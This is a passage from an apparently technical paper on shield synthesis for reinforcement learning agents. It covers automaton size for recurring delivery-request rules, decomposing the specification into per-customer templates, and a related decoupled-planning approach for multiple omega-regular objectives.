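With eleven or more customers, the automaton is larger than the model. With twenty, the product game has more than 160 million positions, even though the grid is no larger than the largest one in the STARs tests. The rules for rescuing divers in Seaquest have the same form, with one rule for each depth segment. However, four such rules require the automaton to distinguish only 16 sets.

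Eleven conditional rules of the form G F p → G F q can require an automaton with at least 11!, or about 40 million, states, which is more than even the 8 million states in the delivery robot's model.

Experience from the synthesis competition points the same way, since constructing the automaton is usually the biggest bottleneck there.

A simpler specification can avoid this growth. It could require the robot to visit every customer again and again, whether or not they have made a request. The automaton then needs only k + 1 states, but the shield would send the robot on unnecessary trips and interfere with the agent more.

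Another option is to keep the rules separate. A template for one customer needs only the robot's cell, whether the customer has just made a request, and whether they are still waiting. This gives at most 169 × 2 × 2 = 676 positions per customer, or 13,520 for all twenty. The shield can apply all the templates at once because they contain only live groups, which don't conflict.

*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) takes a similar approach to path planning. Each objective gets its own policy, chosen independently of the other objectives, and the policies take turns choosing moves. Each policy has to follow certain conventions so that it is compatible with the others. For recurring goals, the policies don't need to coordinate while they run. For objectives that allow certain events only finitely often, a policy also needs information about when its turns come, but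 users can still add objectives without changing the existing policies. The conventions become more demanding as the objectives become more complex.
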